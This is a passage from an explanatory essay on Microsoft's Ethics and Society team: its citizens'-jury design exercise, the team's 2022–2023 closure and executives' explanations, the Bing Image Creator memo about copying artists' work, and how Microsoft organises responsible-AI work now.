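4. For the last 50 minutes, the jurors and the product team work out changes together.

This differs from a focus group, where the company mostly collects participants' reactions to an idea. According to the OECD's *Responsible innovation toolkit*, an entry in the intergovernmental organization's catalogue of AI tools, jurors hear directly from the product's experts, look for common ground and help design solutions. The product's decision-makers also hear directly from the jurors. A focus group might tell the car company that drivers dislike being recorded. A jury could learn that the system needs to listen constantly for its wake word, and then propose a switch that turns off the microphone.

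The exercise is a short version of the citizens' jury, a method for involving the public in policy decisions. The Jefferson Center, which runs such juries, usually wants 15 to 24 jurors but has managed with 12. South Australia's Department of the Premier and Cabinet says a full jury takes four or five months to plan and one to five days to hold. Organizers select the jury pool through a random survey and choose witnesses with a variety of perspectives.

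Microsoft's version is much more practical for a company, but the product team can influence who sits on the jury, and its own members supply the expert testimony. Engineers who sincerely believe in voice control may not think to mention the best arguments against it. Inviting an outside witness, such as a speech researcher or a privacy advocate, would help.

A jury is worth the trouble when a product could seriously affect people who are not represented on the team and the team can still change its plans. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) reviewed 27 toolkits for AI ethics and found that most called for involving a wide range of people but gave little help with doing it, or with handling power inside organizations. Lane's instructions are fairly specific about whom to invite, but they don't require a company to accept what the jurors propose, and jurors who gave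 up an evening may never find out what happened to their ideas.

The product manager can reduce this problem by telling jurors at the start which decisions are still open and answering each proposal in writing afterward. Lane's team already asked product teams to give reasons and evidence when they rejected its advice, and jurors could reasonably expect the same.

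## Why Microsoft closed the team and how the explanations compare

Ethics and Society was at its largest in 2020, with about 30 people. In October 2022 Microsoft reorganized the team, keeping about seven members and moving most of the others elsewhere in the company. On 6 March 2023 it told the remaining members that it was eliminating the team. Platformer reported these figures in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which made the closure public about a week later. Lane had already left by then, and GeekWire's *Tech Moves* had announced her move to Google on 17 January 2023.

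Two Microsoft executives explained the decision. John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, spoke privately to the team in late 2022, and Platformer obtained a recording. Natasha Crampton, head of the Office of Responsible AI, wrote about it on Microsoft's blog in May 2023, after the closure had attracted a lot of attention. Montgomery talked mostly about speed, and Crampton about how best to organize the work.

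### What Montgomery and Crampton said

Montgomery told the team that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella were applying "very very high" pressure to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. He said that much of the team would move to other parts of the organization as a result. One employee asked him to reconsider, saying that the team had always worried about Microsoft's effect on society and that the negative effects were significant. Montgomery said he didn't think he would, because the pressures remained the same, and told the employee, "You don't have the view that I have."

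When employees asked about the team's future, Montgomery said it was evolving and not going away. He said more of the work would happen inside the product teams, and the "central hub" would give up some of its responsibilities. According to Platformer, the remaining employees struggled to carry out their plans with so few people. About five months later, they were invited to a video call for a "business critical update" from Montgomery, where they learned that the team was closing.

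In Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program*, Crampton wrote that in 2022 the company had invested in the team responsible for Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to models such as GPT-4, and had moved former members of Ethics and Society into user research and design teams. Microsoft then closed the rest of Ethics and Society, which affected seven people. She said the decision reflected the company's experience of which structures worked best, and that a single team could not have met its objectives. Nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of their jobs.

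The two accounts agree on most of the facts, including how many people remained and where many of the others went. Montgomery gave an early version of Crampton's argument when he said the work would move into product teams, so the argument predates the press coverage.

Montgomery attributed the reorganization to pressure to ship, which Crampton did not mention. Both could be right, since the pressure may explain when Microsoft acted, and a preference for spreading specialists across the company may explain where it sent them. The recording is probably the better evidence for the October reorganization, because Montgomery was speaking to the people affected and did not expect the public to hear him. However, he may have blamed his superiors because it made the bad news easier to deliver.

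Neither account properly explains the closure in March. If Microsoft wanted specialists in its product teams, it could have moved the last seven members there too, and Crampton did not say why it hadn't. Platformer reported the closure as part of layoffs that affected 10,000 employees, so saving money was probably part of the reason. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, an article for Fortune, similarly argued that jobs that looked redundant were an obvious target in a period of large layoffs.

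Crampton's staff numbers are reasonable evidence that Microsoft had not given up on responsible AI. Seven people is about 5% of the 129 she reported. But she did not break that total down by profession, so it doesn't settle the complaint of one employee, who told Platformer that the closure left a gap in the user experience and overall design of AI products. Microsoft could have hired many lawyers and security testers and still had fewer people doing work such as interviewing voice actors.

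Crampton wrote that Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, chaired the Responsible AI Council, which oversees responsible AI work across the company. One of the two executives Montgomery named as a source of the pressure therefore also helped lead that oversight. Crampton saw this as a sign of commitment, and an executive with both jobs can order a delay that Lane's team could only recommend. But he also has a strong reason not to, because Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year in revenue.

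### The Bing Image Creator memo

The best-documented example of the team's advice on an OpenAI product is a 2022 memo about Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E model to make pictures from written descriptions. Microsoft's researchers tested the tool with prompts that contained only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography. According to the memo, which Platformer quoted, they found the results "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works."

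The team predicted that such copies would damage artists' brands and that the artists' complaints would then damage Microsoft's brand. It thought few artists had agreed to let their work be used as training data. It also objected to OpenAI's new terms of service, which gave users full ownership of the images they made. The team considered it "ethically suspect" to treat the person who typed the prompt as the owner of a picture that reproduced somebody else's work.

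The memo's proposals included blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for that artist. The marketplace could also have shown the artist's real work to users whose prompts were refused. Blocking names would not have stopped people from describing a style in other words, but it would have removed the easiest way to copy one.

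Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither measure and launched the tool in a few test countries in October 2022. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before the launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had led to more work by its responsible AI team. These accounts are compatible, because Microsoft did not claim to have adopted either measure. It also did not say what it had changed, so it is impossible to judge how much the changes helped artists.

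The memo is also a hard test of Lane's argument that ethics adds value. Most of the artists at risk were not customers, so the team described the harm to them partly as a risk to Microsoft's reputation. If the employees are right, the reputational argument did not persuade Microsoft to adopt either proposal. The team had been more successful with Custom Neural Voice, but Microsoft controlled who could use that service. OpenAI had already trained DALL-E by the time the team tested Bing Image Creator, so it was too late to ask the artists first.

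The team must have written the memo before the October launch, when it probably still had most of its staff. The memo is therefore better evidence of the limits of having such a team, especially one with no known power to stop a release, than of what Microsoft lost by closing it. The team did test the tool with artists in mind and put the danger in writing. Platformer pointed out that companies may not welcome written warnings, since they can come out in a lawsuit.

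### A central team or specialists in every product group

Lane's team was already a compromise between the two arrangements, since its members worked beside product teams but had their own managers and colleagues. The 2022 transfers presumably changed who they reported to, so a researcher who had advised a product team from outside now worked for a manager with a product to deliver.

Placing specialists in product teams can improve the work. A specialist who belongs to the team is there when it first discusses an idea, rather than months later, and engineers may find it easier to listen to a colleague who understands their deadlines. But the specialist loses the company of other specialists. The members of Ethics and Society could check each other's reasoning and develop methods together, and a lone researcher in a design team probably wouldn't produce something like Judgment Call. Shared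 methods also need someone to maintain them, and Microsoft's guide for developers now includes only one of the team's three exercises.

Independence is the strongest argument for a separate team. Someone whose promotion depends on a product's launch will find it harder to recommend a delay than someone with a different manager. But Ethics and Society was independent only of the individual product teams. It belonged to the same engineering organization, whose leaders could break up the team when the organization's priorities changed. An ethics group that reported to the board or the legal department would have been safer from that, but probably further from the design work.

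Spreading specialists across product groups gives them more reach than keeping them in one team, but a specialist in a busy group can gradually become an ordinary designer without anyone intending it. Design work keeps coming, and interviews with people who will never buy the product are easy to postpone.

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that Microsoft had embedded ethical principles across the company when she visited several years earlier, but that this was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team in the middle. This is an informed opinion, and Meyer did not report her reasons. Microsoft did keep other central bodies, including the Office of Responsible AI, but none that did design research.

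Four signs would suggest that dispersal had worked:

- The transferred specialists, or their successors, still spend much of their time on ethics work several years later.
- They join products at the start and interview people who are affected but are not customers.
- Microsoft can name features that it delayed, changed or dropped on their advice, including some that would have made money.
- Product groups that never received anyone from Ethics and Society do the same kind of work.

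Staff totals and training figures would not be enough, because both can rise while the interviews stop.

### Who does the work now

Microsoft still divides the work between central bodies and product groups. Smith and Scott lead the Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly for oversight and is made up of corporate vice presidents from across the business, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Below them, leaders in each division put policy into practice with help from the champions in the product groups. Crampton, now chief responsible AI officer, and Teresa Hutson of the Trusted Technology Group introduced the previous year's report in *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Hutson and Crampton, 2025). Jenny Lay-Flurrie has since become head of that group, which GeekWire described in 2026 as covering children's safety, tech responsibility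 and international regulatory work.

This system reaches far more of Microsoft's work than Lane's team could have. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, or almost 50 a week. It also carried out more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. A separate team of testers, the AI Red Team, ran more than 100 operations in 2025 to find how systems could fail or how people could misuse them. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

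A former member of Ethics and Society told Platformer that product teams used to look at the company's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." Microsoft now handles part of that problem with software. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and the system sends them the requirements that apply to it. This is efficient for risks Microsoft already has rules for. The Office of Responsible AI started an Emerging Technologies program in 2025 for newer risks, which advises teams on capabilities such as AI memory before a formal policy exists.

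Microsoft's case studies contain some encouraging signs. Before releasing Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using people's health records, the product team did research with users from different socioeconomic backgrounds and brought in accessibility specialists early. Copilot Cowork, an office agent that sends emails and manages calendars, refuses requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance. This protects someone other than the user, as Ethics and Society tried to do with the meeting-room device. But Microsoft chose these examples itself, and it doesn't connect either decision with anyone from the former team.

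The case study on image generation is less reassuring. Bing Image Creator can now use MAI-Image-2, a model Microsoft built itself. The development teams identified explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks, and they filtered the training data and tested the model with these in mind. The case study does not mention artists, though Microsoft may deal with them elsewhere, for example in its copyright rules. Even so, the memo's question about artists' consent is more pressing for Microsoft now than in 2022, because it can no longer say that another company trained the model.

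### Lane's move to Google

After 18 years at Microsoft, Lane left a few weeks before the closure and joined Google as a senior director on its Technology and Society team. GeekWire quoted a LinkedIn post in which she called Ethics and Society "a vessel for aspiration and standing up for human dignity." She wrote that the team had begun by accepting that people who develop advanced technology have a moral responsibility. The post predates the closure, and neither Platformer nor Meyer quoted her in their reports. It is unclear whether she has discussed the closure publicly since then, and the timing of her departure is not evidence of what she thought about it.

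At Google, Lane began the interview series Dialogues on Technology and Society. Vitale (2024), a photographer who appeared in it, wrote that they discussed the value of telling hopeful stories. Lane later became a vice president. Early in her time at the company, she had proposed the Envisioning Studio, a lab for building AI prototypes, which she went on to lead. According to Briefly's *She pitched a new department at Google*, a summary of a Business Insider interview, her proposal was about three-quarters of a page long because she knew the executive reading it would not have time for more.
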